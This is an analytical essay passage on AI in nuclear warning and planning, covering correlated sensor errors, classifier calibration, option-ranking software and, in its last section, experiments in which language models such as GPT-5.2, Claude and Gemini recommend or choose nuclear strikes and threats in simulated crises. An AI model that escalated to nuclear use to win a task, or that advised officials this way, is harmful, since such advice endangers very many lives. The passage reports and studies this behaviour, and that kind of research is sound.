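Suppose the probability of an attack on a given day (p) is 1 in 100,000, the sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks (d), and the probability of a false alarm on a day without an attack (f) is 1 in 10,000. In a hundred million days there would be 1,000 attacks, of which the sensor would detect 990, and about 10,000 false alarms. The chance that an alarm signalled a real attack would therefore be about 9 per cent.

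The invented false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce one false alarm in 27 years, whereas faults in NORAD's equipment led to two threat assessment conferences in the eighteen months from January 1979. At NORAD's rate, an alarm would imply about a 0.3 per cent chance of attack.

The result also changes with the political situation. If leaders in a crisis put the chance of an attack that day at 1 in 1,000, the same alarm from the same sensor implies a 91 per cent chance of an attack. That may be right, but if the leaders based their estimate on something like the KGB's reports on blood donors, the result would be wrong too, and a better sensor would not correct the mistake in their estimate.

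A second sensor helps enormously, provided its errors are its own. Let c be the chance that the second sensor gives a false alarm on a day when the first has given one. If the second sensor also detects 99 per cent of attacks, independently of the first, then

P(attack | both alarms) = pd² / [pd² + (1 − p)fc].

With independent errors, c is the same as f, 1 in 10,000. Over the hundred million days the two sensors would both detect about 980 attacks, and they would share only one false alarm, so a double alarm would mean a 99.9 per cent chance of attack. If the second sensor repeats half of the first one's false alarms, they share 5,000, and the figure drops to 16 per cent. Much weaker dependence also does damage:

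| Share of the first sensor's false alarms that the second repeats | Chance of attack when both give the alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (independent errors) | 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% |
| 1 in 10 | 49% |
| 1 in 2 | 16% |

An officer who sees two alarms cannot tell from the alarms alone which row of the table applies. Dual phenomenology is meant to keep warning near the top of the table, but software can undo this even when the sensors have nothing in common.

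### How software can make two sensors agree

Sharing data is the most common way for sensors' errors to become linked. When a satellite reports a launch, it makes sense to tell the radar where to look and to let it accept a fainter echo there than elsewhere. The radar then finds real missiles sooner, but it is also more likely to confirm a false alarm from the satellite. If this led the radar to repeat one in a hundred of the satellite's false alarms, an alarm from both would mean a 91 per cent chance of attack. An officer who assumed that their errors were independent would put the chance at 99.9 per cent.

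Classifiers that use different sensors can also make the same mistake if they learned from the same simulation. Developers might train one classifier on infrared data and another on radar data, but generate the examples for both with the same simulation of an enemy missile. If the simulated missile happens to resemble a new space rocket, both classifiers may mistake the rocket for the missile, even though the sensors worked correctly and independently.

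The dependence is strongest if one network takes in both streams of data and gives one verdict. Saltini and colleagues infer from official priorities that strategic warning will use AI to fuse data from several sensors, with fewer false positives and faster confirmation, and they may well be right. Such a network could reduce false alarms because it can weigh faint evidence from one sensor against evidence from the other. But when the network makes a mistake, there is no second verdict to check it against, even if its output is displayed under two headings, "satellite" and "radar".

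Nobody could directly measure c, how often the second sensor repeats a false alarm, for warnings of attack. With one false alarm in 27 years, it would take many lifetimes. Ordinary false tracks occur thousands of times a month, so testers can instead count how many from a satellite have a matching false track on a radar. A high count would be a serious concern, but a low count would be only modest reassurance, because a false track that gets through every filter is by definition unlike the ones the filters removed.

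For that reason, much of the protection has to come from the design. Different teams could build the software for each type of sensor from different data, and each program could produce its assessment before receiving anything from the other. This costs money and loses some of fusion's ability to find faint objects. A command could get most of both benefits by using the fused data to search for launches and the separate assessments to confirm them.

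### Training without an attack

No archive contains tracks from a nuclear missile attack, so developers have to use substitutes. Inknowvation, a database of research awards to small companies, describes a 2020 American missile defence project that shows the usual sequence. A company called TSC wrote prototype algorithms to keep long-range radars from being distracted by harmless objects, and first used a "surrogate problem" to show that the approach was feasible. It then planned to adapt the algorithms to particular radars and test them on real measurements and more detailed simulations.

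Starting with simulated data is sensible, but success on it can mislead. For example, simulated missile tracks may be smoother than real ones because the simulation leaves out some of the vibration and sensor noise. A classifier can then score perfectly by treating smooth tracks as missiles and rough tracks as clutter. Further tests with the same simulator would not reveal the error, and the classifier would label the first real missile as clutter.

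Real data also go out of date. Albon (2026), in *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*, reports that the Space Force has retired the last two satellites of the Defense Support Program, the predecessor of SBIRS, while it prepares a new generation of warning satellites. New sensors differ from old ones in sensitivity, resolution and viewing angle, so archived SBIRS tracks will match incoming data less well as new satellites gradually replace SBIRS. Stengel expects more sensitive sensors to produce more false tracks. A new satellite would supply thousands of false tracks for retraining within a few months, but collecting 83 real ones would take more than a year at the five real events a month that Sodders's figures imply.

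The targets also change. Stengel told C4ISRNET that when a country modifies a weapon or builds a new one, the company must add it to the training scenarios. This works for weapons that intelligence agencies can describe. If a new weapon first appears in an attack, the classifier must rely on its resemblance to older ones. A large attack poses another difficulty, because an archive consists mostly of single launches and small groups. Such an attack might put hundreds of missiles in view at once, with their tracks crossing and the software running at its limit.

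An opponent may also try to make a missile look harmless, or a harmless object look like a missile. Rule-based software is vulnerable to this too, but with a learned classifier it is harder for defenders to know which features the program depends on, and therefore how someone might exploit them. If several sensors use the same model, the same deception could work against all of them. A separate physics-based check, and keeping rejected tracks available for people to review, offer some protection against unforeseen deception.

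### What a confidence score means

Unfamiliar data would matter less if software gave reliable confidence scores. A score is *well calibrated* if it matches how often the software is right, so that nine in ten of the tracks that score 90 per cent are missiles. Software can sort nearly every track correctly and still be poorly calibrated, for example by giving a score of 99.9 per cent to judgements that are right only 97 per cent of the time.

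Because real events are so rare in missile warning, a classifier's score can greatly overstate the chance that a track is real. Developers often train a classifier on equal numbers of real and false examples so that it does not learn to label every track false. If such a classifier is perfectly calibrated for its training set, a score of 99 per cent means that the odds of a track in that set being real are 99 to 1. In the live system, with 1,200 false tracks for each real one, the same score means odds of 99 to 1,200, or about an 8 per cent chance that the track is a missile.

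Developers who know the true proportion can easily correct for it, but the proportion changes when a war begins. If there were ten false tracks for each real one, the same features would justify a probability of 91 per cent. A score corrected for peacetime would then be far too low when accuracy mattered most, and one corrected for war would be too high after the war ended.

The Pentagon's request of September 2026, which Peck describes, demands speed and accuracy, but a bidder could meet both demands and still attach badly calibrated confidence scores to its alerts. To check calibration, testers would have to group past alerts by score and count how many in each group were right, separately for peacetime and wartime data. There would be too few cases to check the highest scores in the rarest situations, so a display that isn't misleading would give a range there or no number.

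### How much ordinary launches can teach

Developers have a good reply to the complaint that there is no attack to learn from. Northrop's filter only has to recognise a missile, not an attack, and a missile on a test flight burns its fuel in much the same way as one with a live warhead. Nuclear-armed states test their long-range missiles regularly. Space rockets, some of them converted military missiles, made more than 250 attempts to reach orbit in 2024. A classifier also needs harmless tracks, and more than 70,000 of these accumulate each year.

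Regional wars have added many examples. Iran attacked Israel with large numbers of ballistic missiles in April 2024 and again that October. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Delta 4*, a collection of the magazine's reports on the Space Force's missile warning unit, crews used the first attack to refine their training, procedures and equipment before the second. This is evidence about people and equipment in general rather than machine learning, but recordings of the attacks, which show many missiles in the air at once, could also train a classifier. The missiles had shorter ranges than intercontinental missiles, so their engines burned for less time and they reached lower speeds.

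There are too few past false alarms to train a model on, but testers can use them to check new software. They can recreate the sunlit clouds of 1983, the moonrise of 1960 and the corrupted messages of 1980, and see how the software responds. Developers who know the test cases in advance will make sure their software passes, so testers should invent variations, such as sunlight at an angle that no satellite has recorded.

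This reply is largely convincing on whether a track comes from a missile, but much weaker on whether the missile is part of an attack. Agahi makes the same distinction, arguing that AI may detect launches well and still lack the political and military context needed to judge the threat. A classifier would easily have identified the Norwegian research rocket of 1995 as a rocket, but that would not have settled whether it was part of an attack.

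The Space Force could answer the narrow question without risk to live operations. It could run a filter alongside the existing process for a year, hide the results from the crews, and then compare them with the crews' decisions. On Sodders's figures, a year would supply about 78,000 tracks but only some 65 real events, so the test would measure the labour saved quite precisely but give only a rough estimate of the risk of missing a missile. Several years of data, or a year that included a regional war, would make that estimate more precise.

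## Software that proposes response options

Once leaders believe an attack may be under way, they have to choose a response. Military planners prepare most of the options years in advance, and the American military has been trying since the 1980s to prepare them faster with software.

### The Survivable, Adaptive Planning Experiment

During the Cold War, the United States had one master plan for nuclear war, the Single Integrated Operational Plan. A military staff in Nebraska wrote it, and revising it generally took eighteen months, according to *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history of the billion-dollar attempt by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to develop machine intelligence.

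The Survivable, Adaptive Planning Experiment (SAPE) began in 1988 and was the only part of DARPA's program aimed explicitly at nuclear war. It was meant to cut the time for revising the nuclear war plan from eighteen months to three days, and the time for assigning weapons to new targets from eight hours to three minutes, so that commanders could retarget weapons even during an enemy strike.

Geist and Lohn (2018), in the RAND Corporation study *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, explain that speed mattered because the Soviet Union had put some of its long-range missiles on mobile launchers. These could move before an eight-hour-old plan reached anyone who could use it. SAPE was to use expert systems, the rule-based AI of the time, to turn reconnaissance data into nuclear targeting plans. B-2 crews would have carried out the plans, and the software would not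 have controlled any weapons directly.

Faster planning would have removed only one of the delays. A launcher travelling at 40 kilometres an hour can be 20 kilometres away after a missile's half-hour flight. This is probably why the scheme relied on bombers, whose crews could look for the launcher when they arrived.

It is unclear what became of SAPE. The three days and three minutes were only goals, and Geist and Lohn write that it was hard to make such applications work with twentieth-century AI. The Soviet Union also collapsed three years after the project began. Planners still needed to be able to change plans quickly. The *Operational Requirements Documents for USSTRATCOM Strategic War Planning System*, written for the later Strategic Command, list requirements for "adaptive planning" separately from those for "deliberate planning". Deliberate planning is done slowly in peacetime, while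 adaptive planning means making or changing a plan during a crisis. These requirements are not evidence that any of SAPE's software survived.

### What is public about Strategic Command's tools

The best public evidence about the present comes from speeches. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) quotes General Cotton's November 2024 remarks on what he wanted from AI. He said that if a president told him what needed to be done, he would now have to ask for a couple of hours to work out how to do it. He would much rather say "give me a couple of minutes" and come back with options.

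In the same talk, Cotton denied that Strategic Command had, or ever would have, anything like the WOPR, the computer that nearly starts a nuclear war in the 1983 film *WarGames*. He went on to name two modest uses for AI, getting through intelligence and surveillance data efficiently and knowing the status of his forces. Both provide information that planners use to develop options. A planner who already knows which aircraft are ready can finish sooner, even if people still write the plan by hand, so Cotton's wish for options in minutes does not necessarily mean that AI would write them.

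A month earlier he had announced that the command was developing "AI-enabled human-led decision support tools" for complex situations with little time. Saltini and colleagues write that command centres already have such software. Their source for its "what-if" simulations is an Air Force modelling agency's paper from 2000, which shows that the idea is old but gives little information about today's displays.

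The term "adaptive planning" can also mislead a reader looking for AI. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld approved an Adaptive Planning Roadmap for the whole department in December 2005, years before modern machine learning.

### Planning tools for conventional forces

The documented successes are in transport. DARPA's program also produced the Dynamic Analysis and Reprogramming Tool (DART), which applied expert systems to the movement of troops and supplies. Planners had to choose ships and aircraft, decide how to load and route them, and predict bottlenecks. Planning a large move by hand took days or weeks. DART was designed to cut this to hours and to generate more than one plan. Roland and Shiman report that the military used it in 1990 to move the Army's VII Corps from Europe to the Persian Gulf.

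The claims for newer tools are similar. Breaking Defense's *Air Mobility Command tries AI to speed up airlift planning* (2024) describes ARTIV, software for calculations that can take hours or days. Paul Selva, a retired general whose company makes the software, said gathering the data now takes five to ten minutes. His estimate covers one step of the work and is not an independent test of finished plans.

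Two DARPA programs come closer to proposing military action. RSPACE, as DARPA describes it, develops decision aids for air operations that start from the commander's intent and help staff put together missions, respond to opportunities and track progress. SCEPTER is more ambitious. Its software searches a huge number of possible moves for courses of action that are "novel and surprising", and a few of the best then go to people and detailed simulators for review.

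Thunderforge is the best-known current project of this kind. In March 2025, the U.S. Defense Innovation Unit gave Scale AI the contract to bring AI into planning at the military commands responsible for the Indo-Pacific and Europe. Staff there would use the system to draft plans and test them in simulated wars. Both commands face nuclear-armed rivals, but the unit did not present Thunderforge as a tool for nuclear planning.

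The Air Force has compared software with officers more directly, in a series of experiments called DASH. In the second, held in Las Vegas in 2025, the software produced courses of action in seconds, while the officers took minutes. Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force said afterwards that not all of the software's plans were viable. The Air Force reported that in the next experiment the best program produced workable plans more often than the officers did. This is progress, though choosing the best program after seeing the results overstates how well the software performed. The problems were also ones where experienced officers could recognise a bad plan.

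None of this shows that such tools are in use for nuclear planning, but they could still affect nuclear decisions indirectly. If commanders followed a conventional planning tool's recommendation to move bombers closer to an enemy's border, the enemy might raise the alert level of its nuclear forces, and a president would face a nuclear crisis. Cotton seems to have had something like this in mind. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI ‘Will Enhance’ Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss* (2024) reports that he called for research into "cascading effects" and the "indirect integration of AI into nuclear decision-making".

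### How the software arrives at a list

The details differ from tool to tool, but most software of this kind works in four steps.

1. People enter objectives and constraints. For an airlift, the objective might be to deliver a brigade within ten days, and the constraints would include the number of aircraft and the length of the runways.
2. The software generates candidates. If a plan has ten parts and each can be done in five ways, there are 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, possible plans. The software discards those that break a constraint and searches the rest for promising ones.
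3. It simulates the consequences, usually many times over with random variations in the weather, breakdowns and the opponent's moves.
4. It scores the results, ranks the candidates and displays the top few.

The idea of software that proposes military options dates from the beginnings of AI research. Geist and Lohn recall that in 1950 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, expected chess programs to lead to machines that made strategic decisions in simplified military operations. A chess program can calculate exactly what position will follow a move because the rules of chess are exact. But nobody knows the rules by which a frightened government decides whether to retaliate, so predicting what would follow a nuclear option depends on somebody's theory of how the enemy will behave.

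Searching more candidates makes this problem worse. Suppose that a thousand plans each have a true value of 50 points, and that the simulation's error is typically 10 points either way. The top-ranked plan will usually score about 82, because errors have inflated its score the most. With only three plans, the top score would be about 58. A search for surprising plans also tends to find ones that score well because the simulator is wrong. SCEPTER's second round of checks in more detailed simulators helps, as long as those simulators do not share the simpler models' mistakes.

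The ranking in the fourth step depends on how much weight each goal receives. Suppose a satellite reports a launch that no radar has confirmed. In this example, which uses invented scores, software rates each of three precautions from 0 to 10 on how well it protects the forces if the attack is real and on how safe it is if the alarm is false.

| Option | Protection | Safety | Total if protection counts for 30% | 50% | 70% |
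|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the radar | 2 | 10 | **7.6** | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| Send crews to their bombers | 6 | 7 | 6.7 | **6.5** | 6.3 |
| Order the bombers to take off | 9 | 3 | 4.8 | 6.0 | **7.2** |

Each option ranks first under one of the weightings, although the facts and scores stay the same. The ranking is therefore a judgement about how to trade one danger against another, but an officer who saw only the ranking would probably mistake it for a military calculation.

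### When is a response justified?

The same is true of the gravest choice, whether to retaliate before the enemy's warheads land. Let p be the probability that the attack is real. Let F be the cost of responding when there is no attack, and M the cost of holding back when there is one, each compared with what the right decision would have brought. Responding then has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, and holding back has an expected cost of pM. Responding is better only if

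pM > (1 − p)F, or p > F/(F + M).

If responding to a false alarm and failing to respond to a real attack are equally bad, a leader should respond once an attack is more likely than not. If responding to a false alarm is ten times as bad, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91 per cent. If it is a hundred times as bad, the threshold is about 99 per cent.

The probability comes from the warning system and carries that system's uncertainty about base rates and shared errors. In the earlier example of two sensors, where the second repeated one in a hundred of the first one's false alarms, the chance of an attack was 90.7 per cent before rounding, just below the 90.9 per cent threshold for F = 10M. A program would therefore recommend holding back, but a tiny change in any of the guesses behind those figures would reverse its advice. A display should not present such a result as a clear recommendation.

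People have to supply the values for harm, and M, the harm from not responding to a real attack, is easy to get wrong. Retaliation does not stop warheads already in flight, so most of the deaths from a real attack would occur whatever the leader did. M should include only the harm that responding would prevent. Suppose an attack would do 100 units of damage, and a prompt response would reduce this by 5 by destroying weapons the enemy had held back. Suppose also that a mistaken launch would bring 100 units of damage in return. A programmer who entered 100 for both harms would get a threshold of 50 per cent. With the correct M of 5, the threshold is 100/105, or about 95 per cent.

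Some strategists would increase M to account for deterrence, because an enemy who expects a prompt response may never attack. But deterrence depends on the enemy knowing the policy beforehand, and if the attack is real, the policy has already failed to prevent it. Others would increase F to count the people who would die in the country wrongly attacked. A president may have views on both questions but is unlikely to have expressed them as numbers. If the software's designers choose the numbers, they will have made part of the president's decision years earlier, perhaps without the president's knowledge.

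The calculation can still be useful. Software could show advisers how the threshold moves as F and M change, and whether all reasonable values lead to the same answer. Advisers could not learn this from a single recommended action.

### The value of one more observation

The threshold applies to a choice between responding now and never responding, but a leader can often wait for more evidence. Suppose that the probability of an attack is 95 per cent and F is ten times M, so the probability is above the threshold for responding at once. A radar will have the area in view in three minutes. It will confirm a real attack 95 per cent of the time and wrongly confirm a false alarm 5 per cent of the time, independently of the first sensor. If the radar confirms the attack, the leader responds. If it does not, the probability falls to 50 per cent and the leader holds back.

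Waiting has its own cost, since some missiles might be destroyed in those three minutes. Let w be the share of M that the delay would lose in a real attack. Measured in units of M, the expected costs are:

| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Respond now | 0.05 × 10 = 0.50 |
| Hold back whatever happens | 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 |
| Wait for the radar, then decide | 0.07 + 0.90w |

If a three-minute delay loses none of what a prompt response could save, waiting is about seven times better than responding now, even though the probability was already above the threshold. Waiting remains better until the share lost, w, reaches about 0.47.

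An observation is valuable only if it could change the decision. If the probability were already 99.9 per cent, a radar that saw nothing would lower it only to about 98 per cent, still above the threshold, so there would be no reason to wait. A radar that always repeated the satellite's errors would also be worthless. Both conclusions assume that the leader trusts the stated probability. A leader who suspects that a hidden common fault produced the 99.9 per cent figure has a good reason to wait for a source that does not share the fault.

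Software that ranks options should list waiting as a separate option and describe what evidence will arrive and when. This would be more useful to a president than another variation on a strike. It would also be fairly easy to build, since the software already computes the missiles' paths and could work out when each radar should detect them.

### Options that never reach the screen

A leader can choose only among the options somebody has thought of, and this was a problem long before AI. From the 1960s to the 1980s, presidents tried to guide nuclear planning to give themselves more choices about the level of destruction, according to the National Security Archive (2020). In a 1974 directive, civilian officials used the president's guidance to tell commanders to develop options ranging from limited to major strikes. But military staff wrote the master plan without civilian scrutiny, so a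 president could ask for restraint without being able to tell whether the plan provided it.

The classic case of a missing option is from 1914. Germany's war plan sent most of its army west against France, on railway timetables that had taken years to prepare. On 1 August, Kaiser Wilhelm II asked General Helmuth von Moltke to send the army east instead. Moltke told him it could not be done, though a German railway general argued after the war that it could have been. This case is the best argument for adaptive planning. If Moltke's staff could have produced a new timetable in hours, the Kaiser would have had an option that might have kept the war out of France.

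Software can also narrow the choice, because it searches only the actions in its database. The settlement of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis included a secret American promise to withdraw missiles from Turkey. A program built to plan the removal of the Soviet missiles from Cuba using only aircraft, ships and troops might have compared millions of air strikes without generating that offer, and its long list of options could have made the search look exhaustive. Military staffs working by hand can also miss options, because they traditionally develop only a few courses of action against the enemy's most likely and most dangerous moves, but a list that short is obviously incomplete.

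A partial remedy is to have people outside the military staff, such as diplomats, write down their own options before they see the software's. The display could also show which constraint ruled out the most plans. If a timing rule had eliminated every option that allowed consultation with allies, an adviser would see this and could ask whether the rule was necessary.

### Order and defaults

The arrangement of a list affects what people choose from it. People tend to favour the first item, the default, and a middle option when the others look extreme. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, joked in his memoirs that officials who wanted to keep the existing policy would offer it to the president alongside nuclear war and surrender.

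Software could produce the same effect without anyone intending it. If a program always includes the least and most destructive plans to show the full range, a plan between them will look moderate, even if it would kill hundreds of thousands of people. Adding an even more destructive plan would make the others look milder.

Defaults have already mattered in nuclear command. When a faulty chip caused a false alarm in June 1980, bomber crews started their engines because of a standing order, which the Strategic Air Command then changed. Software designers should take the same care with default responses. If a screen preselects the recommended response and requires one click to confirm it, but five to request more information, it makes acting easier than questioning the recommendation.

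Deadlines on a display can have a similar effect. TWZ notes that many courses of action would be viable only within certain windows of time. A president needs to know those windows, but a row of strike options counting down to zero would make waiting feel like a loss, because the display would show when each option expires without showing what the president might learn by waiting. Showing the arrival time of the next radar report beside each deadline would give a fairer picture.

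An opponent might also try to influence the list of options. Participants in RAND's 2017 workshops, on which Geist and Lohn base their study, worried that an adversary could hack an AI adviser, tamper with its training data or feed it misleading inputs. Others thought that a proven adviser could reduce human error, and that its "radical transparency" could prevent miscalculation. If a rival government could inspect how the software ranks options, it would be less likely to misread American intentions, but it would also learn which inputs to fake. The participants did not settle the matter, and disagreed even on whether it was realistic to keep such advice strictly human. Researchers have begun to use simulated crises to test how language models behave when asked for this kind of advice.

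### Does speed give leaders more time?

Cotton says that AI can give leaders more "decision space". In the simplest version of this argument, software saves time. Suppose that a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, detection and assessment take 10, and the launch order needs 5 to reach the crews. That leaves the president 15 minutes. If advisers need 6 of them to assemble and explain the options, 9 remain for thinking. Software that cut the 6 minutes to 1 would leave 14. It would not shorten the missile's flight time, so the president would gain all 5 minutes saved.

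Cotton's example fits a slower crisis than a missile attack, one in which a president asks for something that is not in the existing plans, such as a smaller strike or a way of moving forces without appearing to threaten anyone. During a missile attack, planners could not ask the president for a couple of hours. They have also prepared the main options for such an attack in advance, so faster planning would save little time.

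In a slower crisis, with no incoming missile to set a deadline, the time a president takes to decide depends on advisers, rivals, allies and the news, and a delay caused by planning can be useful. On the first day of the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy leaned towards an air strike. His advisers argued for most of a week, during which the Air Force admitted that it could not promise to destroy every missile, and he chose the blockade. It is impossible to know what he would have done if he had had a finished strike plan that first afternoon, but the days before the plan was ready gave its critics time to object.

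Rivals will also react to the software's speed. Geist and Lohn write that SAPE and the systems planned with it would have severely challenged the survival of the Soviet arsenal. They also argue that such a capability can be destabilising merely because others believe it works. A government that thinks its enemy can plan a strike on its mobile missiles in three minutes has reason to disperse them early or make them ready to launch sooner, as the Soviet Navy did with its duty submarines in the 1980s. The American president might then gain five minutes from better software but lose ten because Russia or China had shortened its launch times.

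Speed is therefore easiest to justify when it helps a leader do something other than strike. Quick information about the status of forces, which is what Cotton actually described, lets a president learn that most of the submarines are safe and that there is no need to hurry. Planning a limited or reversible step quickly also helps, since it gives the president an alternative to a large plan prepared years before. Rapid retargeting of an enemy's hidden missiles is much harder to justify, because it mainly makes waiting look dangerous to the enemy.

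The military could find out which effect is stronger on its own side by recording, in exercises, when the options were ready and when the leader decided. If software made the options ready ten minutes sooner and leaders still decided when they did before, they would have ten more minutes to question the options. If they also decided ten minutes sooner, they would have no extra time. Such measurements would test Cotton's hope, but they could not show how a rival would respond.

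## Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Researchers outside government cannot test language models in a real command centre, so they put the models in simulated crises and record their responses. The model plays either a national leader or an adviser to one. Some models escalated to nuclear strikes or threats against cities in most of their games, while others recommended a nuclear strike in less than 2% of their answers. Much of the difference comes from how the researchers set up the crisis.

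### Payne's tournament

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, ran the best-known experiment. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), he had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two states loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had far more nuclear warheads and the other had a much larger army.

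On every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move and announced what it intended to do. It then chose an action without knowing its opponent's choice, and the action could differ from the announcement. There were 30 actions, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The models saw only verbal descriptions, but Payne gave each action a number to measure escalation. He scored returning to pre-crisis positions at 0, all-out conventional war at 100, a tactical nuclear strike on a military target at 450, a threat to destroy major cities at 850, and all-out nuclear war at 1,000.

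| Model | Games in which it reached 450 | Reached 850 | Reached 1,000 | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side reached 450. No model chose any of the eight concessions, even a symbolic one. The mildest action any model took was returning to its starting positions, which made up about 7 per cent of choices.

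The figure of 20 games, or 95 per cent, may overstate the use of nuclear weapons, because Payne ranks a threat against cities above an actual tactical strike, so a model that only made the threat also counts as having passed 450. The effect is probably small, since he mentions just three such threats before anyone had used a weapon. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) gives the same percentage for milder actions, such as announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration. Both sides did that in 95 per cent of games too, but it is a separate finding. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reported that all the models used tactical weapons repeatedly in nearly all simulations. This is too strong for GPT-5.2, which reached 450 in nine of its 14 games.

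Nuclear use also looks more frequent when counted by game than by turn. The two sides made 658 choices in all. Payne lists 28 choices of 450 or more that were followed by another turn. Even if all 42 final choices were also 450 or more, the total would be 70, or about 11 per cent of all choices. Long games give even a fairly cautious player many chances to escalate. If each side had a 5 per cent chance of choosing 450 or more on any turn, at least one side would do so in about four out of five games of 16 turns, the average length.

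Two of the three all-out wars were accidents. Payne's rules gave every nuclear-level action a 5 to 15 per cent chance of accidentally becoming one to three steps more extreme. GPT-5.2 once chose a final nuclear warning (950) and once a campaign of tactical strikes (725), and accidents turned both into all-out war. A forum post about the study is titled *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*. The accident rule does not entirely excuse GPT-5.2, however, because the final warning was one step below all-out war, so any accident would have started one.

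### What the game rewarded

Each turn, the side that took the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. A model could see from earlier turns that escalating gained territory. The game tracked lost territory and destroyed forces, but it did not penalize civilian deaths or simulate governing a ruined country afterwards. A player trying to win under these rules has little reason to concede, so the unused concession options are weak evidence of how a model would advise a leader who could strike a bargain.

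Some of the scenarios also strongly encouraged nuclear use. In one, both sides were told that the enemy was about to launch, that whoever struck first would probably survive, and that success required "decisive nuclear action". Gemini chose all-out war on the fourth turn of that scenario, the only time a model deliberately did so in the tournament. Claude, playing against Gemini in the same scenario, doubted the intelligence and opened by sending its forces back to their starting positions. The prompt therefore did not determine the result, but an experiment that urges a model to strike first partly tests whether the model follows instructions.

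GPT-5.2 reached 450 in all eight games with a deadline, but in only one of six without one (counting both sides of its game against itself). On the last turn of a contest over mineral deposits, it was behind and wrote that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". It then ordered a tactical nuclear strike and won.

If deadlines made no difference, a split as lopsided as one in six against eight in eight would occur by chance about three times in a thousand. But the deadline games also had different stories, including the threatened first strike and a plot to overthrow the government. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the deadline's effect from that of the rest of the scenario. Running the same crisis with and without a time limit would show whether the deadline itself makes the difference. This matters for missile warning because those decisions always have a deadline.

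Payne also found that nuclear threats and strikes rarely made an opponent back down. Opponents de-escalated after 25 per cent of nuclear-level actions, and after 18 per cent of those at 450 or above. (His essay for King's College London gives the 25 per cent figure for tactical strikes.) These results are evidence of how the models respond to each other, but much weaker evidence about deterrence between governments, whose leaders face real consequences.

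### The same choice in another language

A simpler experiment shows that a small change can be enough to alter a model's advice. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a fictional country on a single decision, in the last of ten rounds of a struggle over a resource. Each model recommended a level of pressure from 0 (do nothing) to 10 (nuclear launch). The opponent had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate, so launching guaranteed victory. In the prompt, Touchent wrote that the country's leaders expected to win, and did not mention civilians or ethics. Touchent ran each model 30 times in each of three situations and four languages, for a total of 3,240 runs.

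GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2 launched in at least 83 per cent of runs in every condition, even when their side was already certain to win. The prompt made launching the best move in every case, so these results mostly show that the models played the game as described. Touchent presented the decision as an academic game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. Those refusals would also be relevant to anyone choosing a model as an adviser.

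Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched less often. When its side was already winning, it launched in 40 per cent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. Touchent then added an instruction to the English prompt to write all analysis in English, and the launch rate rose to 93 per cent. When the instruction asked for analysis in Japanese instead, the rate was 37 per cent. The facts of the crisis were the same in every version, so an engineer who added such a line to make a model's reasoning easier to read could change its advice without meaning to.

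Touchent's explanation is that reasoning in Japanese brings up moral considerations, perhaps because of how Japanese texts treat the atomic bombings. In the English runs where its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet launched in one of the 13 whose reasoning contained moral terms and in 11 of the other 17. The model produces its reasoning and its decision together, so this does not prove that the moral terms caused the restraint. The choice of language is not a dependable safeguard. In comparable runs, Gemini Pro 3.1 launched 53 per cent of the time in English, 13 per cent in Japanese, and every time in French and Portuguese.

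### A benchmark without a winner

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested models on short scenarios rather than in a game they could win. The researchers work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, and at Scale AI, the company with the Thunderforge planning contract. Two specialists in international relations wrote the 151 scenarios, about half of them on escalation and the rest on arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing which real country was making the decision and adding sentences that raised the pressure. They gave each prompt five times to each of eight American and Chinese models, collecting about 380,000 answers.

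In the escalation scenarios, each model recommended one of five actions: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of answers. Nuclear threats were much more common. Together, the two nuclear options made up between 8 per cent of answers (Baidu's ERNIE) and 23 per cent (Zhipu's GLM). Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended not escalating more often than any other model, in 58 per cent of answers, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent.

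The models' choices depended more on which country they were advising than on added pressure. They chose a nuclear option in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and about 10 per cent when advising the United States, although the scenarios were otherwise identical. Telling the models that the state's survival was at stake and raising a nuclear strike as a possible response increased the share by at most 8 percentage points. Jensen and colleagues do not call the differences between countries bias, because some states do threaten to use nuclear weapons early. But an analyst who asked such a model what North Korea was likely to do might get an answer that reflects North Korea's reputation in the training text, and mistake it for a judgement about the current crisis.

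Despite its "no escalation" answers, Gemini chose not to cooperate on arms control 69 per cent of the time. A procurement office that tested models only for escalation would have missed this.

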